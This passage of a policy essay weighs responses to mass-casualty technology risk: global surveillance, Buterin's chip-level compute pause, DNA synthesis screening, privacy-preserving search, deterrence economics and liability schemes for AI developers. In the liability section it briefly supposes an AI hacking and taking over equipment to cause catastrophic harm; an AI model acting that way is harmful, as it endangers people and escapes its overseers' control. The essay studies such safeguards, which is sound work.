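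Marlinspike's argument does not cover mass killing either. People can judge a law against destroying a city without seeing it broken, whereas voters may have to see same-sex couples before they can judge a sodomy law. A future majority is also unlikely to see a successful attack as an early sign of progress. Tolerating a small risk of such attacks therefore needs a different defense, such as the cost and danger of preventing them all.

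The argument for tolerating some violations does apply to the rules meant to prevent mass killing. To stop it early, a government has to forbid acts that are harmless in themselves, such as owning certain materials or doing certain research. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, the government confiscates batteries. Officials can easily make such rules too broad, and people who break them may help show that they are.

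This objection also applies to a surveillance system whose use spreads to enforcing other laws. People carry mobile phones to make calls, but Marlinspike notes that one phone company, Sprint, answered 8 million law enforcement requests for customers' locations in 2008. Minnesota could have used a Panopticon to enforce its sodomy laws before 2001, even if the legislature had paid for it to stop terrorists. Most of this objection would disappear if a government could reliably restrict the system to plots against whole cities, so the objection depends mainly on whether anyone can trust such a restriction.

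### Faster progress and the risk of a surveillance state

Some defenders of rapid technological progress accept Bostrom's urn metaphor but reject his conclusion. They point out that one ball can change the color of another. An engineered virus would be far less dangerous in a world with cheap vaccines, good protective equipment or better immune systems. Even easy nukes would do less damage if people lived very far apart. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, it helps to draw several balls at once, because the two may come out together. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. The antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming out before the black ball if people draw one at a time, and a 72 percent chance of coming out before or with it if they draw five at a time.

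Speeding up all research could also help. If the antidote is due ten years after the danger, doubling the pace cuts the wait to five years.

But a defense must be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. One could count something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together, but that makes the conclusion true by definition and leaves open whether such antidotes exist. Bostrom's definition of a black ball has a similar problem, because it excludes a virus that ordinary masks would have stopped. Neither definition settles how much a real defense would cost or when it would be ready.

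The same critics make a better argument on Bostrom's own terms, which is that a global surveillance state could itself increase the risk of catastrophe. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history within their own borders. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and hold back inventions that might help its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. And it might do its job badly, just as many states keep subsidizing pollution even though they have the power to stop.

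A supporter of surveillance could reply that the world needs it only for a dangerous period. The critics answer that nobody has explained how to take such powers back afterwards. They have not shown that a surveillance state would be more dangerous than a pathogen that could kill billions, and it is hard to see how they could. But they do show that surveillance could also lead to catastrophe. Air filters and vaccines may fail to stop an attack, but a dictator could not use them to control people.

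### Whether the defenses would arrive in time

Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that with half a century to prepare, society could build all the defenses he wanted. But they thought AI might match human abilities within about three years and far exceed them three years after that. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous ones with rules that would anger powerful people.

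Biology has a similar deadline. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses. She thinks there is still time to build layers of defense, but that they should be in place before AI-enabled bioweapons are plainly within reach or someone shows that they work.

The surveillance Bostrom describes would also take years to build, so the objection does not by itself favor his side. Partial defenses are probably more useful than partial surveillance. If half the buildings in a city have good air filters, fewer people catch the virus, and people also catch fewer colds in years without an attack. A plotter can escape surveillance that covers only half the world's countries by moving to one of the others. But partial defenses may not cap the damage. If filters cut the reproduction number from 3 to 1.5, the outbreak is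 slower and smaller, but it can still infect more than half the population.

Buterin's own answer is to buy time, because he thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He would start with liability law. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval every week. The bodies could only approve all the chips at once, so no government could exempt its own army.

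This is a form of central control, which he otherwise distrusts, and he tries to keep it narrow. It would not apply to consumer devices, and he expects that people would resist extending it to them because going online for a weekly signature would be a nuisance. He sees both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because he assumes that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

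## The case for monitoring only a few critical points

Buterin's emergency brake would control industrial AI chips but not personal laptops. Supporters of chokepoint monitoring want governments to take the same approach more generally, monitoring a few suppliers and no one else.

Monitoring a few critical points also changes who has to fear a penalty. Someone who wants to kill millions may not care about prison, but a company that sells laboratory supplies has assets and wants to stay in business, so a fine for careless selling can influence it even when no threat would influence its customer. In Shavell's terms, the supplier is easy to find and usually able to pay.

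Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures of this kind, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers more strictly, and running background checks on staff in certain laboratories. But these measures would not have helped against easy nukes, because their ingredients are widely available.

### DNA made to order

Bostrom's main example of a chokepoint is DNA synthesis. A laboratory that needs DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it back, or buy a *benchtop synthesizer* and make the DNA in-house. If only a few closely watched companies had DNA synthesis machines, they could check every order.

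Researchers at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. They found none as promising, as they explain in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026). Almost everyone who engineers a pathogen that could cause a pandemic needs synthetic DNA, whereas many other supplies matter only for a narrow class of pathogens. An order for DNA, unlike one for pipettes, also reveals what the customer wants to make. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA as long as a gene.

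*Synthesis screening* means that, before shipping an order, a company uses software to compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Checking the sequence is already cheap. In one study that IFP cites, checking the customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

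### Who has to screen

Leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade. The US government first attached a screening condition to its research money in April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers could declare for themselves that they did. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

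The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

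Bostrom's proposal would keep synthesizers away from the public. The US policy instead lets funded laboratories buy them, provided the machines run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. The policy also allows some offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals do not have to follow the policy. A later administration can also change it without asking Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news story, gives the reactions of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that people could still split a dangerous order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new synthesizers, so machines already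 in laboratories remain a risk. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever route an attacker took.

Congress could extend screening to every supplier, and NTI wants it to do so by merging two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The House bill dates from August 31, 2026, and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

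The European Union's planned screening rules are a security measure within a broader Biotech Act that would mostly loosen regulation. The European Commission presented a draft in December 2025, and politicians and industry were still debating it in July 2026, as The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reports. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) describes one dispute unrelated to security, over longer monopolies for drugs.

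Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening so they can keep selling to the US market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### One supplier that does not screen

IFP argues that screening can work even though an attacker needs only one careless supplier, as long as the attacker cannot tell which supplier that is. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it.

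Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, which is IFP's target for 2030, and that nine in ten of those would recognize a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would then fail 72 percent of the time. If each failure has an even chance of ending the attempt, because the police step in or the attacker gives up, about 44 percent of attackers eventually get the DNA (0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5)). The figure is 100 percent if attackers are persistent and nobody follows up on refused orders, or if attackers know which suppliers to avoid.

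Low coverage does little to stop attackers. On the same assumptions, raising it from 10 to 20 percent lowers their success rate only from 95 to 90 percent, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent lowers the rate from 44 to 32 percent. IFP's own, more detailed model shows a similar pattern, with the benefits growing quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent.

These figures leave out people who never place an order because they fear discovery, and IFP expects much of the benefit to come from deterring them. LoJack is weaker evidence of such deterrence than it looks, because professional thieves steal many cars and even a small risk per car adds up, whereas someone planning a single attack may need only a few orders. But a person who doesn't fear prison may still fear getting caught before the attack.

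The American policy also makes it harder to hide from attackers which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing a list of those suppliers, because attackers would know which ones to avoid. But researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified, and an attacker could probably find out too. Some uncertified suppliers will screen anyway, so an attacker who buys from one would still face some risk.

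The 80 percent target also requires a lot of international cooperation. By IFP's count, 25 percent of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. Even if all of them complied, coverage would be only 69 percent, so about a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen. The target can't be met without China, though leading Chinese suppliers have taken steps to improve their biosecurity.

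Screening reduces the number of attackers who get what they need, but an attack that goes ahead does as much damage as before. By Bostrom's arithmetic, stopping 56 percent of attackers would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 6 to 12 percent. Screening is worth having at about a dollar per customer, but it cannot replace defenses that limit the damage.

### Buying time

Chokepoints also tend to disappear as tools get cheaper. Microbiologists first made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, at a cost of $300,000. IFP puts the price of the materials today at less than $1,000, so the cost has halved about every three years. Synthesizers are likely to become more common and to make longer sequences.

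Many supporters of chokepoint monitoring therefore see it as a way to gain time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains the idea for AI in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching what last year's best model could do gets much cheaper. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, not the best one. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

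Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first the authorities would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been easier because weapons still depend on enriched uranium. Even so, they have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary interventions.

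Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and helping power grid operators secure their computers. Limited controls, such as a delay before companies release powerful models openly, make the buffer longer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start earlier.

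How much time a control adds to the buffer depends on whether it blocks the use of a capability or only raises its price. Suppose a capability costs $100 million when it first appears and its price falls by a factor of ten every year, reaching $10,000 after four years. A rule that keeps everyone from using it for a year adds a year to the buffer, but a rule that doubles the price adds less than four months.

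Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI models that help novices make known pathogens. IFP reports on a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to language models from mid-2025. The models did not help much with the full set of tasks, but novices with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The Sentinel Bio researchers would bet that later models will help more.

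Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. She would be pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. Getting defenses to everyone takes time even in an emergency. Low-income countries waited more than two years for enough Covid vaccine, in the fastest rollout in history. The buffer helps only if somebody uses the time to build defenses, and a government may feel less urgency to do so once it has a control in place.

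### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

As a dangerous tool spreads, the authorities have to check more people, nearly all of them harmless, so how much each check reveals matters more. Ordinary data sharing is hard to limit because anyone with a copy of the data can use it for other purposes. *Structured transparency* means arranging the flow of information so that people can get the answer to an agreed question without seeing everything else.

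The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave an example in a 2018 talk. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it, but will then see everything else in it. If a trained dog sniffs the bag first, the officer opens it only when the dog barks. If the dog is never wrong, the officer learns whether there is a bomb and nothing more about anyone who isn't carrying one. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

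Cryptography can do something similar with data. In another of Garfinkel's examples, the police believe that one person robbed three banks, and they want to know who made phone calls near all three. Suppose a different phone company holds the records for the tower near each bank. The police could demand all the records and search them, which would expose tens of thousands of people. A method from 2014 shows them only which phones appear in all three sets of records.

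In one method, each company shuffles its list and scrambles every phone number with a secret key. It then passes the list to the other companies, which scramble it again with their own keys. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so a number on all three lists becomes the same string in each. The companies compare the strings and jointly unscramble only those that appear on all three lists, so the police receive perhaps one or two numbers. The companies can see how long the lists are and how much they overlap, but not who else is on them.

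The question has to be narrow enough that few innocent people match it. If a city had a million phones and the tower near each of three robbed banks recorded a random 10,000 of them, about one innocent person would appear on all three lists by chance. After only two robberies, about 100 would appear on both lists. The real numbers would be higher, because people who live or work near one bank often pass the others.

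DNA suppliers could use a related method to catch dangerous orders that a customer has split among them. Each supplier knows only its own part of the order and does not want competitors to see what its customers buy. The suppliers could run a joint computation to check whether the parts add up to something dangerous, and alert an investigator only if they do. This is harder than matching phone numbers, especially if the customer uses several names. IFP mentions early work on a shared clearinghouse for such orders, but considers the problem unsolved.

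Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further in his 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia*. He sketches a system in which AIs inside a secure facility search rich data for signs of hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism, but can report only specific threats. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Strong evidence allows access to more data, much as it would justify a subpoena, and several parties must approve sensitive steps. Drexler acknowledges that the system would be complex and that people would have to trust its design and operation.

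His system hides most of what it collects but still collects a great deal about everyone. A DNA supplier that screens its orders never has the rest of that data. Structured transparency can therefore make chokepoint monitoring less intrusive, but it can also make total surveillance easier to accept.

Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" is an ambitious version of the same hope. He asks, without offering a design, whether a system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that Apple seems to do little harm with what it knows about him, even though it knows far more than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple cannot imprison him, as he recognizes, so its restraint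 is weak evidence of how a police force would behave. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, which suggests that designers could improve on them.

### Widening a narrow system

Software is easier to redirect than a dog trained to smell explosives, which cannot search bags for banned books. Police who can identify a bank robber from cell tower records could use the same method to identify everyone who attended three protests, just by choosing different towers.

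Technical safeguards can make abuse harder. Bostrom's rule that several independent parties must consent would stop a corrupt official acting alone. Garfinkel describes a cryptographic method that lets an agency prove it is still following the rules the public approved while keeping some of the details secret. A limit on the number of searches works like a harm ceiling for abuse. If a system allows 1,000 searches a year and each returns at most five names, it can expose at most 5,000 people a year, whoever is in charge. But a government that controls all the parties can raise the limit, and a legislature can approve worse rules.

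The better protection is to collect data that has few other uses. A government that took over a DNA screening system would learn what each laboratory is working on. That information could help it steal trade secrets but would be of little use for finding dissidents. Phone records and Drexler's rich data would be much more useful for that.

Even so, the list of chokepoints can grow. IFP would extend similar controls to collections of live pathogens, contract research companies, remotely operated laboratories and AI models for biology. These controls would still mainly affect people who do biological research. If people could do the same work in an ordinary kitchen, a government would have to give up the controls or start monitoring homes.

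## What punishment can do once harm is bounded

A fine can influence a DNA supplier because the supplier has assets and wants to stay in business. Supporters of harm ceilings expect punishment after the fact to control most other people too, if defenses cap the damage from each violation. How well this works depends on whether the violator is a careless company or somebody who wants to do harm.

### When a penalty deters

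The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in 1968. A person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A one-in-five chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 20, so it stops someone who would gain 10 but not someone who would gain 30.

This condition doesn't include the harm to other people, which matters only when a government decides how large the penalty should be. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the ideal fine as the harm divided by the chance of capture. If a violation does 100 of harm and the police catch one offender in four, the fine should be 400. Offenders then pay 100 on average, and go ahead only if they expect to gain more than that. But nobody can pay more than they own, so when the ideal fine exceeds a person's wealth, it won't deter some acts that do more harm than good.

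If the courts always find the culprit, the person in Shavell's example who owns 300 expects to pay 30 for an act with a one-in-ten chance of causing 1,000 in harm. The expected harm is 100, so this person will go ahead with acts worth between 30 and 100 to them, even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

If defenses lower the harm to 600, the expected harm is 60, and the only acts that punishment should deter but doesn't are those worth between 30 and 60. If defenses lower the harm to 300, there are no such acts.

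The person still expects to pay 30, so the threat is no stronger than before. If the act is worth 50 to them, they commit it at all three ceilings. But at a ceiling of 300 the act's expected harm is only 30, so an economist who adds up gains and losses no longer wants to prevent it.

That reasoning suits a factory that makes something useful and occasionally poisons a river, but not a terrorist, because hardly anyone would count a terrorist's satisfaction as a benefit. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell note that some writers object to counting the gains from harmful acts at all. If society ignores those gains, it will want more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence. The penalty must then outweigh whatever the attacker hopes to gain, and a lower cap on damage helps only if it reduces that gain or makes capture more likely.

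### Companies that cannot pay

For companies, closing the gap between the harm and the largest payable penalty can be enough. In a footnote to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer worth $5 billion that faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and cut the risk to 1 percent. Advanced measures cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1 percent.

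Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, but it can't lose more than its $5 billion. The table shows the cost of each set of measures plus the expected damage.

| Safety measures | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society if the harm is $200 billion | Expected cost to society if the harm is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $4,000 million | $100 million |
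| Basic | $60 million | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer chooses basic measures because they are cheapest for it. Comprehensive measures would be best for society if the harm could reach $200 billion, but basic measures would be best if outside defenses limited it to $5 billion. The cap doesn't make the developer more careful, but it makes the existing level of care sufficient.

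Ramakrishnan prefers a *negligence* rule, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Because a careful developer might then escape liability, it has a reason to do more than the minimum even when a disaster would bankrupt it. On his numbers, a developer would choose the advanced measures if they guaranteed that a jury would clear it, because they would cost $50 million and it expects to lose $60 million with basic ones. Comprehensive measures would cost $200 million even with that guarantee, so a developer that cared only about money would skip them.

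So far we have assumed that the courts always find the offender. If they find only a fraction *p* of offenders, the ideal fine is the harm divided by *p*, and the offender can pay it only if the harm is no greater than *p* times their assets. For someone who owns 300, the ceiling on harm has to be 150 if the courts find half of all offenders, and 30 if they find one in ten. A fine on the dangerous act itself allows a higher ceiling, because it is based on the expected harm. If the act causes harm one time in ten, the ceilings rise tenfold, to 1,500 and 300.

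In an interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). The interviewer compared this with the roughly $10 million that US regulators assign to a human life. At that value, a company could insure itself for about 1,000 deaths, or 500 if it expected to pay twice the harm because courts caught only half of those responsible. An outbreak that started with 100 infections and had a reproduction number of 0.8 would produce 500 cases, so it would just fall within the lower limit even if everyone infected died. In his own paper, Weil assumed that companies could insure up to $1 trillion, which would raise the 1,000-death limit to 100,000, but he considers the true figure an open question.

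Few individuals could pay for even one death. A state can imprison them instead, but Polinsky and Shavell recommend doing so only after fines have exhausted a person's wealth, because prisons are expensive. Prison sentences also have a maximum. If killing ten people already brings a life sentence, the law cannot threaten a longer one to discourage the killer from trying to kill ten thousand. Economists call the effect of graded penalties *marginal deterrence*. A kidnapper, for example, has a legal reason to spare the victim only if murder brings a heavier sentence than kidnapping. A harm ceiling can limit the damage when no heavier sentence is available.

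### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, the chance of capture and the size of the penalty are interchangeable. A 10 percent chance of 20 years in prison and a 50 percent chance of four years both come to two years on average. Since catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker concluded that the state should set fines as high as possible and spend less on police.

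Research on actual crime suggests the opposite. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in a 2013 essay, which the US National Institute of Justice condensed for policymakers. The condensed version, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of capture "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even very harsh sentences do little to deter criminals who think they will probably get away with it. The police deter crime mainly by making capture seem likely.

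Later reviews agree on the ranking, though not with the same confidence. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrowed the claim from the certainty of punishment to the certainty of apprehension. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, called the overall evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to job opportunities, but much less that it responds to harsher sentences. A review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), reports that studies of police presence consistently find an effect, while studies of lengthening already long sentences find a modest one at most. The speed of punishment may matter too, and NSI (2024), a paper on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranks speed below likelihood and above severity.

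Polinsky and Shavell offer a plausible reason why long prison sentences deter less than expected. The first years may be the worst, because of the brutality and stigma of prison, and many offenders care little about what happens to them in the distant future. Doubling a sentence then makes the threat much less than twice as strong.

Most of these findings concern ordinary criminals, who usually hope to go on living normally afterwards, so the findings may not apply well to somebody who plans a single mass killing. If they do apply, a government that rarely finds the culprit would have to get better at finding people, because it can't make up for that weakness by threatening severe punishment.

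### Finding the attacker

A harm ceiling should help preserve the means to investigate and prosecute an attack. After an attack that kills a few hundred people, there are still detectives, laboratories, phone records and witnesses. After one that kills a tenth of the population, much of this may be unavailable, and the surviving officials will have more urgent work than preparing a trial.

A ceiling also forces anyone who wants to do more harm than it allows to attack repeatedly, which gives the police time to catch them between attacks. Suppose someone wants to kill 10,000 people, no attack can kill more than 2,000, and the police have a 30 percent chance of solving each attack before the next. The attacker would have to get away with the first four attacks to carry out the fifth, and the probability of that is about 24 percent. The police would not have this time if a single attack could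 kill all 10,000, or if the attacker could launch all five at once.

In biology, though, a small attack may be harder to recognize as an attack. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) points out that a laboratory can hide weapons work within legitimate research, and that a weapon's effects may be delayed or ambiguous. Doctors may also attribute a contained outbreak of 500 cases to nature or an accident. Good defenses could give investigators more time but less evidence, since a contained outbreak provides fewer samples than a pandemic.

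Bidwell and Bhatt write in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats* that US policy statements and budgets made deterrence through attribution the main tool against biological weapons. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a capability the United States still has to build. They want investigators to be able to determine quickly whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it began.

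The report's main proposal is to turn Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), a research program of the US intelligence agencies, into a permanent service with a national reference library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves behind. The library would cover laboratories and platforms known to work with dangerous pathogens. The report also calls for tools that can recognize organisms designed largely by AI, and for links to intelligence and police databases. An attacker who worked outside the known laboratories would be harder to match, so the library would probably be most useful against insiders and state programs.

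Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Acquitting guilty people lowers the expected punishment for crime, and convicting innocent people reduces the advantage of obeying the law. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the two error rates add up. If courts acquit 20 percent of the guilty people they try and would convict 10 percent of innocent ones, a penalty of 300 deters only as much as a penalty of 210 would without errors.

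Poor attribution causes a further problem between states. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party but gets an unreliable signal of who that is. They find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose two hostile states are equally likely to be behind any untraceable attack, and the victim retaliates against any state it considers at least 40 percent likely to be guilty. Both have reason to hold back. If one triples its attacks, it is behind 75 percent of all attacks. The other is then only 25 percent likely to be guilty, so it can attack without fear of retaliation.

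A state that survives an attack with its institutions intact, and does not expect a larger one within days, can wait for better evidence before it retaliates. This extra time may be the most useful thing a ceiling on damage provides for attribution between states, though leaders would have to resist public pressure for a quick response.

### Giving the attacker less to gain

In Shavell's example, the offender gains 50 however much harm results. But someone who wants destruction for its own sake gains less when the maximum harm is lower. Suppose such an attacker values an attack at half its expected harm, and the expected penalty stays at 30. If the attack has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000, it is worth 50 to the attacker, who goes ahead. If harm is capped at 600, the attack is worth 30, which only equals the expected penalty. If harm is capped at 300, the attack is worth 15,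 and the same penalty deters it.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder named this effect *deterrence by denial* in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. Denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. Denial can work even when nobody can identify the attacker, and it can influence some people who do not mind dying but would hate to fail.

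The Harvard report's "deterrence by resilience" relies on much the same effect. It aims to make adversaries doubt that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues nonetheless present it as a new framework and describe both denial and punishment as increasingly insufficient. The framework is new mostly in the measures it includes, from laboratory rules and early detection to faster drug trials and domestic drug manufacturing.

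By the same logic, a country that visibly copes badly with a natural outbreak may encourage a deliberate one by showing adversaries what it might achieve. Buccina, George and Weber warned in *Biological Deterrence for the Shadow War* (2021) that the inadequate initial American response to Covid-19 could make biological weapons more appealing to the country's adversaries, though nobody has shown that any government changed its plans because of the pandemic.

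Denial works poorly when attempts take few resources. An attacker compares the likely gain with the resources needed and the expected penalty. In many cyberattacks both the resources and the penalty are close to zero, so it makes sense to keep trying even if each attempt will probably fail. This may be why the Stimson Center (2025) considers defense and resilience alone insufficient to reduce cyberattacks. It argues that holding people accountable for unlawful or irresponsible behavior online would help deter attacks.

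The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who wants publicity may be content with ten deaths, while someone who wants as many deaths as possible may switch to a weapon that the defenses do not cover. The ceiling deters neither attacker, although it still limits the damage the publicity seeker does.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way to make liability work without first capping the worst-case damage. He starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. Everyone might be dead, the courts might have stopped working, or the damages might exceed what any company or insurer could pay. He would make the company pay for that risk earlier, when one of its systems causes a smaller harm that could easily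 have been much worse. The court would add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of the victim's actual losses, to reflect the catastrophe that did not happen.

In Weil's example from the interview with Filan, the odds that a system would kill a million people were one in 10,000, and the odds that it would kill everyone on Earth were one in a million. These chances amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. At $10 million per life, the company should expect to pay $81 billion. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit over a near miss, the award in that lawsuit has to be $810 billion, about eighty times what he believes insurers now cover.

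Weil's scheme would be much easier to carry out with a ceiling on harm. If defenses could limit both disasters to 10,000 deaths, the same chances would amount to about one expected death, and the award would be around $100 million. His proposal is usually an alternative to capping the damage, but it would work best if the damage were already capped.

Juries would have to estimate the probability of something that never occurred. Weil doesn't think they need to be accurate, as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. He is more worried that American law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on unrealized risks, so he expects that legislatures would probably have to act. They could also require AI companies to carry more insurance as their systems gain dangerous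 capabilities, so that a risky project would need a cautious insurer's approval.

The larger difficulty is that near misses may be rare. In the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, Weil conceded that the scheme would not work very well if AI company leaders expected few near misses. A company might also learn to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. To discourage this, Weil would make the award depend on how far the measures that prevent the small accident would also prevent the catastrophe. This is sensible, but to apply it, a court would need to know a great deal about how AI systems fail.

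Ramakrishnan also argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers, since a record of what they knew can support punitive damages. It can also reward riskier ways of releasing a model. If a developer lets anyone download a model and a criminal uses it in a cyberattack, the victims may never prove which model was involved. If the developer had run the model on its own computers, they might have been able to tell from its logs. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and calls for regulation before harm occurs. Weil puts more emphasis on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He sees it as an advantage that the government does not have to know how to make AI safe, because liability leaves that problem to the companies with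 the most expertise.

### Making the defenders liable

Buterin would consider extending liability beyond AI developers and the companies that offer AI services to the owners or operators of equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, and uses to do catastrophic harm. In *d/acc* he expects this to create a broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computers and biological facilities.

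Of all the liability proposals, this one is the most closely connected to harm ceilings, because it penalizes the people who could lower them. A data center's owner has a known address and usually some money, and can improve security even if nobody ever identifies the hacker. But an owner can be judgment-proof too. If hijacked equipment in a small laboratory could start an epidemic, neither the laboratory nor the hacker could pay for the damage. The rule could also punish owners for a crime they had taken proper care to prevent, unless courts excused them.

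Owner liability would also partly answer the objection that people who feel protected take fewer precautions. The standard theory barely covers this, because Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave out people's efforts to protect themselves. In Buterin's imaginary pandemic, this complacency could determine whether the outbreak ends. If 60 percent of people followed the advice, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 2.4 would die out. If good air filters made people complacent and only 40 percent followed it, the number would fall only to 1.44 (0.6 × 2.4) and the outbreak would keep growing.

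An estimate of the harm ceiling should assume the precautions people will take once the defenses are in place, which may be fewer than they take now. Defenses that work without anyone's cooperation, such as filters built into a ventilation system, are less vulnerable to this drop than ones that depend on daily choices.

Companies relax their precautions for the same reason, and up to a point they should. Ramakrishnan's developer needs only basic safety measures if the damage cannot exceed $5 billion. But if the ceiling fails and the damage can reach $200 billion, a developer with basic measures imposes an expected loss of $2 billion, compared with $200 million under comprehensive ones. Choosing basic measures saves the developer $190 million in safety costs. Letting companies take full advantage of the ceiling would be unwise unless people are confident that it will hold.

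### Limiting damage between nuclear states

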